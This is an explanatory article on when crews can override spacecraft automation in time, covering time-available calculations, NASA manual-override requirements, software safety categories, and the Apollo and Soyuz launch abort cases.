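# Human override of automated and AI systems on crewed spacecraft: when a person can step in fast enough

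## How to tell whether a person has time to step in

Crewed spacecraft fly largely under automatic control. Computers steer the vehicle, monitor the engines during launch, guide a capsule to its docking port and regulate the cabin air, while astronauts on board and flight controllers on the ground supervise them. When the automation does the wrong thing, a person can usually override it. An override is any human action that takes precedence over the automatic system, from pressing an abort button to flying by hand. NASA's rules for crewed vehicles require a manual override, but whether it can work depends first on whether people can respond before the fault does harm.

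Most of this automation is conventional software that follows rules engineers wrote in advance. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) gives simple examples that apply to both satellites and crewed craft, such as turning towards the sun when power falls below a set level or entering a safe mode when something looks abnormal. The software that aborts launches, docks capsules and controls cabin pressure on vehicles such as Soyuz, Crew Dragon and Orion is far more elaborate, but public descriptions suggest that it also follows rules written in advance. An AI system here means one that gets its behaviour from training on data. On crewed spacecraft, such systems have so far appeared mainly as assistants and experiments, separate from the flight controls.

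Software's authority doesn't depend on how engineers built it. A rule-based autopilot can have full command of a vehicle, while a designer can restrict a neural network to giving advice. Baker and Phillips grade spacecraft on a scale that doesn't depend on machine learning, from level 0, where the craft can do little on its own except enter safe mode, to level 5, where it plans and runs its own mission. At level 3, the software starts to act on its own plans for dealing with faults, without waiting for approval from the ground.

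### The last moment to act

Suppose a capsule is 35 metres from a space station and closing at half a metre per second when its docking software fails to start braking. If nobody steps in, the capsule will hit the station 70 seconds later. This interval is the time to harm, which runs from the wrong action (here, a failure to act) to the first irreversible damage or injury.

The crew cannot use all 70 seconds, because the capsule takes time to stop. If the thrusters reduce its speed by 0.025 metres per second every second, it needs 20 seconds to stop and travels 5 metres in that time. At its original speed it would cover those 5 metres in 10 seconds, so the crew must start braking at least 10 seconds before the capsule would have hit the station, which is 60 seconds after the fault. If they start at 65 seconds, the capsule still hits the station, but at about 0.35 metres per second instead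 of 0.5.

The other quantity in the comparison is the crew response time, the time people need to notice the fault, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out.

Nuclear safety has the fullest account of how to compare the two, in NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, a 2021 manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It belongs to human reliability analysis, the practice of estimating how often people fail at tasks on which safety depends. The manual's timeline starts with the event that sets off the trouble and ends when action no longer does any good, typically because something has suffered irreversible damage. Analysts first take off the delay before any cue reaches the operators. In the capsule, if the display shows nothing odd for the first 15 seconds, the crew has 45 seconds and not 60. With that delay included,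 the sum is:

time available = time to harm − delay before the cue − time the override needs to take effect

Under the deterministic test, a person can prevent the harm if the crew response time is shorter than the time available.

NRC instead counts the last item, the time the override needs to take effect, as part of the time required. In the manual's example, operators must cool a reactor by 250 °F at no more than 100 °F per hour, which takes at least two and a half hours however quickly they start. The analyst can put those hours on either side of the inequality, as long as they are counted once. Leaving them out is a serious mistake, because pressing the button is often the shortest part of an override.

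NASA's design standards include a comparable idea. Under *5.0 Human Performance and Error*, a set of requirements updated in February 2025, successful crew performance depends on reaching the desired outcome within the "time to effect", and alerts should also arrive within that time. The text does not define the phrase, but it most naturally means the time until harm occurs. If so, the wording is too loose for alerts, because an alarm one second before a collision would meet the requirement but be useless.

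### Noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting

Crew response time is easier to estimate in pieces. In a 2022 version of its method for analysing particular events, NRC separates five functions: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, execution of the action, and coordination between teams.

Detection can be the longest stage when the fault is that something failed to happen. If a capsule doesn't brake when it should, the crew feels the same as when coasting as planned, so they have to notice the problem from a number on a screen. A thruster that fires by mistake is easier to notice because it jolts the cabin.

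Understanding means working out from the cues what has gone wrong. The range reading might be false, or it might be right and the software might be failing to act on it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, makes the same distinction using a self-parking car that is about to roll over tree roots. The driver should know whether a camera is dirty or the system cannot interpret the image. Herrmann argues that people need this knowledge to judge whether and where to intervene. That is true of a careful correction but much less so of an emergency, when a crew may do better to get away first and diagnose afterwards.

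How long a decision takes depends heavily on how much of it people worked out beforehand. NRC's list of decisions ranges from a simple go or no-go on a prepared action to inventing a new plan. Flight rules and checklists exist largely to move decisions towards the quick end of that range. Execution includes everything between the decision and its result, such as reaching the panel, fetching tools and putting on protective equipment, which in a spacecraft may be a pressure suit.

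A crew seldom works alone, so its response time includes any exchange with mission control needed to confirm the diagnosis or authorise the response. NRC considers that coordination may be the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate for complex scenarios.

### Abort, takeover and switching to a backup

The kind of override determines which of these stages takes longest. An abort stops the operation and moves the crew or vehicle to safety, using a routine worked out long before the flight. The crew only has to recognise that things are bad enough to abort, without knowing why, and the action may be one button or handle. But an abort usually ends the operation and can itself be dangerous, so people have a reason to hesitate.

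Starting a takeover can be as quick as starting an abort, but the person must then control the vehicle or system by hand. The pilot needs to know the vehicle's current position, speed and rotation, and someone who has been watching passively may not. The vehicle also has to respond well to the controls. When the automatic control has failed, NASA asks for its best handling grade, which it associates with control delays below a tenth of a second in urgent tasks.

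The crew can also keep control automatic by switching to a backup computer, sensor or set of thrusters. This requires little skill and may take effect within seconds. But the crew must diagnose the fault correctly, since changing computers will not fix a false sensor reading. If both computers run the same software, the backup may repeat the error.

Herrmann instead divides interventions in AI systems into interrupting the process for a while, taking over its detailed control, and temporarily changing the data, thresholds or rules on which it runs. Herrmann deliberately excludes the emergency stop, reserving the word "intervention" for actions after which the AI can resume its work. This definition suits offices and factories but fits spaceflight badly, because in the fastest emergencies an abort may be the only override there is time for, and it doesn't matter then whether the autopilot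 can resume. Changing a threshold is more useful for slow processes, such as controlling cabin temperature.

### When the response time is not one number

The deterministic test works well when it clearly shows that a person doesn't have time to step in. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, looked at crashes of partly automated cars and had usable data for ten rear-end collisions. In seven of them, avoiding the crash would have taken braking harder than 0.7 g, so no driver could have prevented it. In the other three, harder braking would have been enough. Ten crashes are too few to give a rate, and cars are not spacecraft, but the seven cases are examples of the time available being zero or less, where training and better displays would not have helped.

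It is harder to show clearly that a person does have time, because the answer depends on the response time the analyst assumes. Aviation has long used fixed values. Guidance for testing autopilots allows a pilot 3 seconds to recognise a failure in climb, cruise or descent, 1 second on approach and none just before touchdown. Sherry and Bashatah trace a related assumption, 3 seconds for the pilot's reaction, to a circular of July 1968. They object that a test pilot knows which failure is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot expects no failure and, with reliable automation, may not be watching closely. The same objection applies to spacecraft, where a crew may monitor an automatic approach that has worked every time before.

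Human reliability analysis replaces the fixed value with a distribution. For NRC, the chance that a person fails for lack of time is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. If F(t) is the probability that the response takes no longer than t, and g(t) is the probability density of the time available, then

P(too late) = P(time required > time available) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] g(t) dt, taken over all t from zero upwards.

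The integral is the chance that the response takes longer than the time available, averaged over the possible values of that time according to how likely each one is. If the time available is a known number A, the integral reduces to 1 − F(A), the share of responses that take longer than A. NRC has applied the method to a confined-space scenario with 60 seconds available, as well as to the slow accidents of power reactors.

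For the time required, NRC recommends a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the response time follows the familiar bell curve. Most crews then cluster around the median and a few take very much longer, which is what analysts see in recorded completion times. Two numbers describe the curve: the median m, and a spread s, the standard deviation of the logarithm. With a fixed time available,

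P(too late) = 1 − Φ( ln(A/m) / s ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution that any spreadsheet contains.

In the capsule example, the crew has 60 seconds and sees the fault at once. The crew figures used here are illustrative, not measured on astronauts. If the median response takes 30 seconds and the spread is 0.5, then ln(60/30)/0.5 is about 1.39, and about 8 per cent of responses come too late. The deterministic test, using the median, would have passed this design with 30 seconds to spare. With a spread of 0.8, the share of late responses rises to about 19 per cent, although the median is unchanged. If the median response takes the full 60 seconds, half of all responses come too late whatever the spread. With the original median and spread, the 15-second delay before the cue leaves only 45 seconds and raises the share of late responses from 8 to about 21 per cent.

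The result depends heavily on the spread. The NRC's value of 0.28 comes from operators' actions in nuclear control rooms, and the NRC cautions that it may be too optimistic for work elsewhere. With a spread of 0.28, the capsule crew would be late less than 1 per cent of the time. That value may not apply to a crew that is suited, weightless and surprised, even though astronauts train at least as hard as reactor operators.

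People also tend to underestimate the median, because they imagine the task going smoothly. NRC reports that an interruption lengthens a task by 30 to 100 per cent, not counting the interruption itself. If the median of 30 seconds rose by that much, between 19 and 50 per cent of responses would be late.

The time available is also uncertain, and treating it as fixed understates the chance of failure. In an NRC example, operators typically need 20 minutes and have 30. If the 30 minutes is fixed, the chance of failure is about 0.013 per cent. If it varies, with a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35, the chance is 0.29 per cent, more than twenty times as high. When the analysts describe the same variation with a different standard curve, the Weibull distribution, they get 2.5 per cent. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper on the same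 calculation, points out that a single figure for the time required can also mask the risk from differences among crews and plant conditions. Very small probabilities from this method depend on the far tails of the curves, where there is the least data, so they are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

### From a tolerable risk to a time margin

The calculation can also run backwards, from a tolerable share of late responses to the time that a design must provide. Sherry and Bashatah propose that regulators ask for this kind of proof. They would take many runs of a procedure, count those that finish too late, and accept the design if the share is below 0.1 per cent. For a lognormal response the required time is m × exp(s × z), where z is 2.33 for a share of 1 per cent and 3.09 for 0.1 per cent. With the illustrative median of 30 seconds, the results are:

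| Spread | Late responses with 60 s available | Time needed for 1% late | Time needed for 0.1% late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.7% | 58 s | 71 s |
| 0.5 | 8% | 96 s | 141 s |
| 0.8 | 19% | 193 s | 355 s |

At the widest spread the 0.1 per cent standard calls for almost six minutes, to accommodate a response that typically takes half a minute.

The tolerable share of late responses is the tolerable risk divided by the fault rate, so less reliable automation must give the crew more time to be equally safe. Suppose the docking software fails to brake once in 1,000 dockings. If 8 per cent of responses are late, late responses cause about one collision in 12,000 dockings. If the programme will accept one in 100,000, the late share has to fall to 1 per cent, and with a spread of 0.5 the crew needs 96 seconds instead of 60. If the software fails ten times as often, the crew needs 141 seconds.

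Designers can give the crew more time in several ways, and slowing the approach is often the easiest. If the capsule approaches at a quarter of a metre per second, the time to harm doubles to 140 seconds. Braking takes only 5 of those seconds, which leaves the crew 135, and the share of responses that come too late drops from 8 per cent to about 0.13 per cent.

People can also press the wrong switch or misread the situation when they have all the time they need, and NRC estimates the probability of such errors separately. If that probability is E and the probability of acting too late is L, the total chance of failure is 1 − (1 − E)(1 − L). NRC cites a study of maintenance in German nuclear plants in which workers made an error about once in 490 times when operating a circuit breaker under normal conditions, and once in 33 when connecting a cable between test equipment and a control cabinet.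 More time hardly changes such rates, although it may let people notice and correct their mistakes. If the capsule's override were as easy to get wrong as the cable connection, errors alone would cause one collision in 33,000 dockings, three times the accepted number, however slowly the capsule flew. The designer would then have to make the action as simple as operating a breaker, or add an independent monitor, a separate and simpler automatic system that stops the main controller when it crosses a limit.

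## NASA's rules on manual override

NASA requires a human-rated vehicle, one it has certified as acceptably safe to carry people, for crewed missions where it has decision-making authority and is responsible for the crew's safety. The technical requirements are in NASA-STD-8719.29 (NASA, 2023). Under requirement 4.4.2, the crew must be able to manually override higher-level software control and automation, such as software that starts an abort or changes the configuration or mode, unless the switch to manual control would itself cause a catastrophic event. NASA defines a catastrophic event as one that kills or permanently disables someone on board, or an unplanned loss of a major part of the crewed vehicle that could do so.

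NASA's broader requirement 4.4.1 is that the crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the vehicle wherever the mission needs it or wherever this would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort. That should already lead a programme to include a manual override, but NASA says it made the override a separate requirement because it considers software at the top level of a vehicle so critical.

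The words "higher-level" limit the rule, so NASA doesn't expect a crew member to work the individual valves that meter propellant into an engine. A throttle that moves several valves at once is enough. Requirement 4.5.1, on flying the vehicle, is stricter. The crew must be able to command any flight path that the flight control system can produce, and choosing from options offered by the automatic guidance isn't enough. The most robust arrangement is an independent flight control system that bypasses the failed one. At a minimum, the crew's controls must bypass the guidance, which works out where the vehicle should go, and connect directly to the flight control system, which moves it. This minimum lets a pilot overcome bad guidance but probably not a fault in the flight control software. A waiver for Crew Dragon and a dispute over the Starship lunar lander both concern how much manual control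 is enough.

### What the exception covers

The exception matters most for functions that work too fast for a person. Some control loops correct a vehicle's attitude many times a second, and if a rocket would break up while a pilot was taking over, NASA does not require an override. Requirement 4.5.1 also exempts the climb through the atmosphere, roughly the first 100,000 feet (30 km). The rocket has to stay very close to its planned path and angle during this climb to avoid structural or heat damage. Manual control would add nothing because a pilot could only follow the guidance.

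In phases of flight too fast for a person to step in, safety has to come from redundant hardware, generous margins or another automatic system. When a monitoring system detects that a rocket is about to fail catastrophically, NASA considers the time before the failure takes effect too short for a human decision and requires the abort to start automatically. The crew must also be able to start an abort themselves and, under 4.4.2, to block an automatic one where feasible.

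As worded, the exception depends on whether changing to manual control would be dangerous, not on whether it would be quick enough. In the previous section's docking example, the crew had to start braking within 60 seconds of the fault. A manual mode that took 65 seconds to engage would satisfy the wording of 4.4.2, because switching to it does no harm, but the capsule would still hit the station. NASA's rationale adds that the transition has to be feasible, which might rule out such a design. The programme and NASA's Technical Authorities, who oversee safety independently of the programme's management, make the decision.

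NASA considers evidence about time at certification. *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions*, a checklist in NASA's software engineering handbook, includes analyses of the time to effect, test results for aborts and crew overrides, and a comparison of the time crew procedures take with the time to effect. That comparison is essentially the deterministic test, but the checklist doesn't specify a margin. A programme must also have approval for every use of AI in flight software before deployment.

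### From directive to standard

The override rule is older than the 2023 standard. It was previously in chapter 3 of NASA's directive NPR 8705.2, *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems*, whose revision C took effect in July 2017. NASA's policy is to keep technical requirements out of its directives, so it moved that chapter into NASA-STD-8719.29 and left the certification process in the directive. NASA describes the move as a direct transfer with no new or changed requirements.

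The transfer seems to have left at least one incorrect cross-reference. The rationale for 4.4.2 cites 4.3.1, which is about tolerating failures, as the paragraph from which a programme should derive the override. The requirement for crew control is in 4.4.1, and the parallel passage in NASA's rules for deep-space vehicles cites the equivalent of 4.4.1.

*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (HEOMD-003; Bayt, 2024) sets NASA's human-rating rules for landers, surface habitats and other vehicles that go beyond low Earth orbit. It excludes the Orion capsule and its Space Launch System rocket, which remain under NPR 8705.2. The override requirement is the same in substance in both documents, including the exception.

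NASA does not appear to have revised the rule in 2025 or 2026. In May 2026 its handbook listed only the original version of 4.4.2. In September its overview of human rating still listed the 2017 directive and the 2023 standard, although the directive has a printed expiry date of July 2022. The overview also lists a separate human-rating requirement for the ability to override and shut down automation and robots. NASA will probably revise the 2023 standard, because it accepted many comments from its own experts to address in a later edition. That edition is meant to fit NASA's Moon and Mars plans and its commercial partnerships.

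### When nobody steps in

Requirement 4.3.9 requires the vehicle to be capable of autonomous operation of any function whose loss would be catastrophic. NASA defines "autonomous" as independent of mission control and other systems on Earth, so a function that the crew performs by hand could meet the definition. Under the guidance in NASA's *Autonomous Operation*, the vehicle must also be able to put itself into a safe state without human action if contact with Earth fails or the crew is absent or incapacitated. The binding requirement covers only independence from Earth, so a programme could meet it and still rely on a healthy crew.

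How much independence from outside control a deep-space vehicle needs depends on how quickly a hazard could cause harm. Bayt allows the response to some slowly developing hazards to depend on Earth if a return vehicle is present, since the crew can leave. For critical functions in general, the goal is full independence, although each programme decides how far to go.

The rules on failure tolerance also limit how much a design may rely on a late rescue. Under NASA's requirement 4.3.1, a vehicle must survive at least one failure without a catastrophic event, and emergency equipment does not count towards this. A launch escape system, for example, does not count because it may save the crew from an exploding rocket but does not prevent the explosion. Ending a mission early with the vehicle's normal systems can count because it may prevent the catastrophic event.

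In a note to the same requirement, NASA calls it highly desirable for performance to degrade predictably, leaving time to detect a failure and, where possible, recover from it. Such a design has a longer time to harm, which gives both people and automatic systems more time to respond. But this is only a preference, and the note sets no minimum time.

Software failures are difficult to handle because they often affect every computer at once. Bayt describes the common-mode failure, in which all the computers running the same program encounter the same unexpected condition, such as a division by zero. Backup computers running that program then don't help, and the only remedy may be to restart the flight computers, which can take longer than the time to effect (the time between a failure and its harmful consequence).

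Programmes can deal with this in three ways. The preferred way is to provide a different system, possibly with different software, that can fully control the hazard. If there is enough time before the harm occurs, the programme may instead plan to repair or restart the software. Where neither is practical, it can ask for an exemption and accept the risk. Exemptions cover what Bayt calls "blackout zones", phases of flight in which no safeguard could act in time. A crew override would help in a blackout zone only if it worked faster than the safeguards the analysis had ruled out.

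A designer therefore has to build a vehicle that lets the crew take control from the software at almost any time and that stays safe if they never do. These aims are compatible in principle, with the automation dealing with a fault first and the crew as a further defence, but they conflict in the design of particular controls. A switch that lets the crew disable a faulty protective function also lets them disable a working one, leaving them without that protection if they later fall ill.

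NASA's rules make overrides hard to trigger by accident. Under requirements 4.3.3 and 4.3.4, a vehicle must tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator, even after a system failure. NASA's rules for safety-critical software require at least two independent actions to override a software function. Under NASA's *Inadvertent Operator Action*, if redundant computers are already running, the crew needs a separate command to disable each one. If the backup has to start up first, the crew needs two separate commands to disable the single active computer. Any manual recovery must still finish before the hazard occurs.

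Each extra step leaves the crew less time to respond. If a second action added 5 seconds in the docking example, the crew would have 55 seconds for the rest of its response instead of 60. For the same illustrative crew, the share of late responses would rise from about 8 to about 11 per cent. That increase may be acceptable to prevent accidental overrides during docking, but a 5-second delay could be far too long in a launch emergency.

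### Rating software by whether anyone can stop it

Engineers also consider whether a person can step in when they decide how thoroughly to check software. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, sorts software functions into five software control categories, numbered from most to least autonomous. A function's category depends on how much authority the software has and whether a person or another safeguard has time to stop a hazard. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) notes that software with greater autonomy takes more effort to assure.

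The standard uses categories because engineers cannot estimate software's reliability as they do for hardware. The same difficulty weakens any safety calculation that needs a fault rate for software, such as the one for tolerable late responses in the previous section. As LDRA, a supplier of software-testing tools, explains, the category and the severity of the possible harm together give a criticality index, which sets the minimum checking. For a hazard that could kill, the scheme works like this:

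| Category | Who or what can prevent the harm | Index | Minimum checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Nobody and nothing in time | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Independent safeguards in time, or an operator who acts at once on the software's display | 1 | As for category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | A person or other controller who must complete the command or decision, backed by several independent safeguards | 2 | As above, without code analysis |
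| 4. Influential | The software informs an operator, but avoiding the harm requires no operator action | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | Not applicable | 5 | No safety-specific work |

The docking software that should have started braking at 35 metres has direct control of the thrusters. The crew has 60 seconds to step in, so the function fits category 2, provided that the override does not pass through the software that failed. If the fault occurs when the capsule is already closer than the 5 metres it needs to stop, nobody can prevent the collision and category 1 applies. Because a collision could kill the crew, both categories lead to index 1 and to analysis of the code itself. The extra time would reduce the checking only if the possible harm were less severe. If the worst outcome were $5 million in damage, for example, category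 1 would still lead to index 1, but category 2 would lead to index 2.

Software that controls the removal of carbon dioxide from a cabin usually leaves the crew far more time to step in, because the gas builds up slowly. If the software runs the equipment by itself, however, the function is still category 2 with index 1, because bad air can also kill the crew. To reduce the checking, the designer has to give the software less authority. For example, the software could detect a failing air scrubber and propose a switch to the spare, which a crew member would have to confirm. If independent sensors, alarms and stored absorbent also protect against each hazardous condition, the function fits category 3 with index 2, and the minimum checking no longer includes code analysis.

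But that design depends on someone being awake and well enough to confirm the switch, and NASA's guidance on 4.3.9 calls for a vehicle that can make itself safe without the crew. So a change that allows less checking under the military scheme could require another automatic safeguard under NASA's rules.

NASA's software safety guidebook contains a similar scheme, with its own control categories and a software risk matrix. It accompanied NASA's *Software Safety Standard*, last issued in 2013, which NASA replaced in June 2020 with a broader standard on software assurance and safety. The main test is now simpler. NASA treats software as safety-critical if a hazard analysis shows that it meets any of five criteria, which include contributing to a hazard and controlling a safety-critical function. Engineers account for other independent protection when they define the hazard.

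By this test, the braking software and the automatic carbon dioxide controller are both safety-critical, and both fall under the same general rules. According to NASA's *Human Rated Software Requirements*, developers of human-rated software must meet the agency's Class A software requirements and 14 further requirements from the 2023 standard. In an earlier edition of the software rules, NASA lists life support alongside rendezvous and docking as examples of in-space software.

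NASA requires a demanding form of test coverage for safety-critical code, in which testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. This rule applies even when a fault would take a long time to cause harm, but the extra time widens the choice of safeguards, because under requirement 4.3.5 the method of containing dangerous software behaviour depends on the phase of flight and the time to effect. A programme might plan for the crew to restart a carbon dioxide controller, but it would need a much faster safeguard for a thruster.

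### Whether manual control is worth its risks

The main argument for requiring an override is that nobody can test complex software thoroughly enough to rule out dangerous behaviour, which NASA accepts in its explanation of 4.3.5. A crew with an independent way to control the vehicle may also still be able to do so after a common-mode failure disables every computer running the same program. People may also have information that the automation lacks. NASA requires that both the crew and ground controllers be able to start an abort during launch because it expects them to have access to more data than an automatic abort system.

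An override also protects against automation that is too cautious. If a faulty sensor triggers an unnecessary abort, the abort may be more dangerous to the crew than continuing. NASA's requirement for crew control covers preventing aborts as well as catastrophes, which is one reason to let a crew override automatic aborts.

In *Supervisory Control with Dual Tasking in Post G-Transition Vehicle Landings*, McDonnell, Weiss and colleagues call crew override critical to mission success when a landing does not go as planned. They note that the body's adaptation to weightlessness can be harmful when gravity changes, so a crew may have to take manual control when it is least fit to do so.

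The objection to manual modes is that they add complexity and new chances for error. Each one needs its own displays, controls, software and tests, and designers have to ensure that every switch between automatic and manual control is safe. NASA's documents support much of this objection. In discussing redundancy, NASA warns that the complexity of a failure-tolerant design can make the whole system less safe, and the same reasoning applies to a manual backup. NASA also lists accidental or mistaken operator input as one of the main causes of erroneous software behaviour.

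A manual mode may also be hard to use when the crew needs it. NASA requires the best grade of handling only while no failure has degraded flight control. After such a failure, NASA may accept the next grade down, so the pilot could be taking over a vehicle that is harder to fly than the one the crew mostly trained in.

Simple arithmetic shows where the balance lies. Let p be the chance that the automation fails dangerously on a given docking, s the share of those failures that a crew with manual control would prevent, and q the chance that the manual mode itself causes an accident on a docking. The manual mode improves safety if

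p × s > q.

As docking software becomes more reliable, a manual mode has to be safer to be worth having, because the crew has fewer failures to correct. Suppose the software fails once in 1,000 dockings and the crew prevents 92 per cent of the resulting collisions, the share of responses that were in time in the earlier example. The manual mode is then worth having unless it causes an accident more often than about once in 1,100 dockings. If the software fails only once in 100,000 dockings, the limit is about one accident in 109,000 dockings.

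The value of p is largely unknown for unforeseen faults, where a human backup can help most. A low failure rate in tests is weak evidence about such faults. This uncertainty is a reason to keep some form of override, though not necessarily a full set of flying controls.

The case for manual override is strongest for simple commands. When an uncrewed spacecraft manoeuvres close to a crewed one, the crew must at least be able to command it to hold or stop, to continue, or to break off its approach. These commands need no piloting skill and relatively little extra software, and they use routines that engineers can test before flight. Full manual flight covers more unforeseen situations, but it adds more complexity and requires more training, and the pilot needs enough time to take control and then fly.

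## Launch aborts: Apollo's detection system and two Soyuz escapes

When a crewed rocket fails during launch, the crew's best chance is usually to get away from it. On Apollo and Soyuz, a solid-fuel rocket on a tower above the capsule could pull the crew clear. This launch escape system has to fire before the failing rocket explodes, because the blast wave at first travels faster than the capsule.

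NASA's *Warning Time Required by the Apollo Spacecraft to Successfully Abort* (1966) calculated how long before an explosion of Apollo's Saturn V rocket an abort had to begin for the spacecraft to escape. The required warning was up to 3.30 seconds for the first stage, 5.88 seconds for the second and 3.50 seconds for the third, including 0.20 seconds for the escape system to react. The first stage needed the most warning on the launch pad, where the tanks were full and the ground reflected the blast. The second stage needed more warning than the others because NASA assumed that its hydrogen and oxygen would explode with 60 per cent of the force of the same weight of TNT, compared with 10 per cent for the first stage's kerosene and oxygen. NASA believed these percentages were too high, but it also left the fireball and flying fragments out of the calculation.

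The override needs 3.30 seconds to take effect, so the crew has that much less time to respond. If the first stage explodes on the pad 5 seconds after the first cue, the crew has 1.7 seconds to notice the cue, decide and turn the abort handle. If it explodes after 3 seconds, even an instant response is too late.

An automatic abort can also come too late. Boeing's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Emergency Detection System Analysis, SA-504* (1969) found that in some failures the rocket would exceed its structural limits within half a second of the abort. Boeing made what it considered a conservative assumption, that the rocket would then explode immediately. The study therefore recommended trigger limits that would start an abort before the structure failed but would not guarantee the crew's survival.

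### How Apollo divided the decisions

*Apollo Experience Report* (Hyle, Foggatt and Weber, 1972) describes how NASA gave each abort decision to whoever had both the information and the time to make it. If an upper stage shut down too early, ground controllers chose the kind of abort, because they could track the rocket's path better than the crew could. They also watched for slow drifts off course, which the crew might not notice. The crew and the emergency detection system, a network of sensors and relays that could start an abort by itself, handled failures that would quickly destroy the rocket.

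The detection system was hard-wired logic, with nothing learned from data. It worked much like an independent monitor, although it shared some equipment with the rocket's control system. NASA's flight manual for the Saturn V that launched Apollo 8 in December 1968 gives these limits:

| Sign of trouble | Limit | Who started the abort |
|---|---|---|
| Turning in pitch or yaw, first stage | 4 degrees per second | Automatic system |
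| Rolling, first stage | 20 degrees per second | Automatic system |
| Loss of engines, first stage | Two of the five below 90% of rated thrust | Automatic system |
| Structural break | Between the rocket's instrument unit and the spacecraft | Automatic system |
| Dangerous angle to the airflow, 50 to 100 seconds into flight | 100% of the predicted break-up level, together with a roll error of 6 degrees | Crew |
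| Turning in pitch or yaw, upper stages | 9.2 degrees per second, plus a second cue | Crew |

The commander started a manual abort by twisting a handle anticlockwise, but only after two separate cues. IBM's *Apollo-Saturn Emergency Detection System Description* (1966) explains that the cues had to come from different sensors. An engine-failure light and a report of the same failure from the ground counted as one cue because both relied on the same switches, while a light and a felt loss of acceleration counted as two. The rule protected the crew from acting on a faulty sensor, but finding the second cue took time.

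If information from the ground conflicted with the cockpit instruments, the crew was to trust the instruments. Controllers could light an abort lamp or call for an abort by radio, but NASA warned that in a large share of time-critical failures, particularly at liftoff and stage separation, the crew would have to act before either signal reached them.

Hyle and colleagues list crew and ground response times among the constraints on abort planning, but they give no reaction time in seconds for the launch. The closest figure is the 100 seconds allowed for crew procedures after a slow deviation. Controllers had to call for an abort while the spacecraft would still have 100 seconds of free fall before it descended to 300,000 feet (91 km).

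Some failures fell between these extremes. The ring joining the first and second stages was supposed to drop away about 30 seconds after the first stage. If it stayed on, the engine area would overheat and could reach the abort limits within 25 seconds. A cockpit light gave the crew the first cue and Mission Control gave the second, so the crew and Mission Control had to complete their exchange within those 25 seconds.

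Two minutes into the flight, the commander switched off the automatic triggers for turning rates and engine failures. The rocket's sequencer also disabled them before the centre engine's planned shutdown about five seconds later. Boeing had found that after 120 seconds the crew would have enough warning to abort manually. In its simulations of the second stage, no malfunction broke the rocket's structure, so the timing of an abort was less critical.

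The crew still couldn't rescue every situation in the later part of the climb. One response to trouble in the second stage was to drop it early and continue on the third, but Boeing advised against this once the rocket was out of control. By the time anyone recognised the need and reacted, the rocket could be turning faster than 3.5 degrees per second, which might make the third stage lose control too.

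### The pad fire of September 1983

A Soyuz crew had much less control over its escape. On 26 September 1983 Vladimir Titov and Gennady Strekalov were on the pad at Baikonur, waiting to fly to the Salyut 7 space station. According to Drew Ex Machina (2019), a faulty valve let pressurised nitrogen into a fuel pump in one of the boosters. With no fuel to slow it, the pump's turbine spun until it broke, and kerosene leaked out under the rocket.

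| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 90 seconds before planned liftoff | The valve fails, the pump breaks and fuel starts to leak |
| Within the next minute | The kerosene catches fire |
| Exact time uncertain | The launch director sees flames through a periscope; the escape command fails because the fire has burned through its cables |
| About 20 seconds after the failed command | Controllers fire the escape rocket by radio |
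| About 2 seconds later | The rocket explodes |

The 20-second interval comes from Spacefacts' *Launch failures* and the 2-second interval from NASASpaceflight (2018). If both are right, the controllers used 20 of the roughly 22 seconds they had after the cables failed.

The radio command was slow because two people had to send it. AmericaSpace's *‘We Were Swearing!’ Thirty Years Since Russia’s Brush With Disaster* (2013) reports that two controllers, in separate rooms more than 20 miles (32 km) from the pad, had to press their buttons within five seconds of each other. This guards against accidental firing, but in an emergency the controllers have to coordinate after the team has already lost time realising that the first command failed.

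The crew knew something was wrong. Strekalov heard strange noises from the rocket, tightened his harness and told Titov to do the same. But the capsule had no control for firing the escape system. A cockpit handle with its own wiring might have saved most of the 20 seconds, although the two men couldn't see the fire and would have had to judge by sound and the alarmed voices on the radio.

### Soyuz MS-10, October 2018

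Thirty-five years later, an automatic system made the decision to abort. Aleksei Ovchinin and Nick Hague lifted off from Baikonur on 11 October 2018, bound for the International Space Station. About two minutes later, the rocket's four side boosters were due to fall away from its core. A sensor on one of them failed, so a valve that should have pushed the booster's nose clear did not open. Bergin (2018) reports in *Soyuz MS-10 abort caused by sensor failure at booster separation* that the booster slid down the core and ruptured a propellant tank. Investigators traced the failure to a sensor rod that workers had bent by nearly 7 degrees while assembling the rocket.

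The fullest timeline is by Zak, in *Soyuz MS-10 makes emergency landing after a launch failure*:

| Time after liftoff | Event |
|---|---|
| 114.6 seconds | The escape tower separates, as planned |
| 117.8 seconds | The boosters separate at a height of about 50 km |
| 119 seconds | A cabin camera shows violent jolts |
| 122 or 123 seconds | The automatic system fires two escape motors on the nose fairing, and two more 0.32 seconds later |
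| 160 seconds | The crew's capsule separates from the rest of the spacecraft |
| 165 seconds | Ground control mentions a booster failure |
| 19 minutes 41 seconds | The capsule lands |

The ground's message came more than 40 seconds after the escape. The crew had felt the jolts by then, but jolts are common when stages separate, so they would have been a poor cue for a manual abort. The automatic system used a clearer sign, starting an escape if the rocket swung more than 7 degrees off course at this point in the flight. It also showed a failure warning on the crew's console. People made the slower decisions, such as how to descend. Around the time the capsule separated, the crew took mission control's advice and selected a ballistic descent, a steeper and simpler way down.

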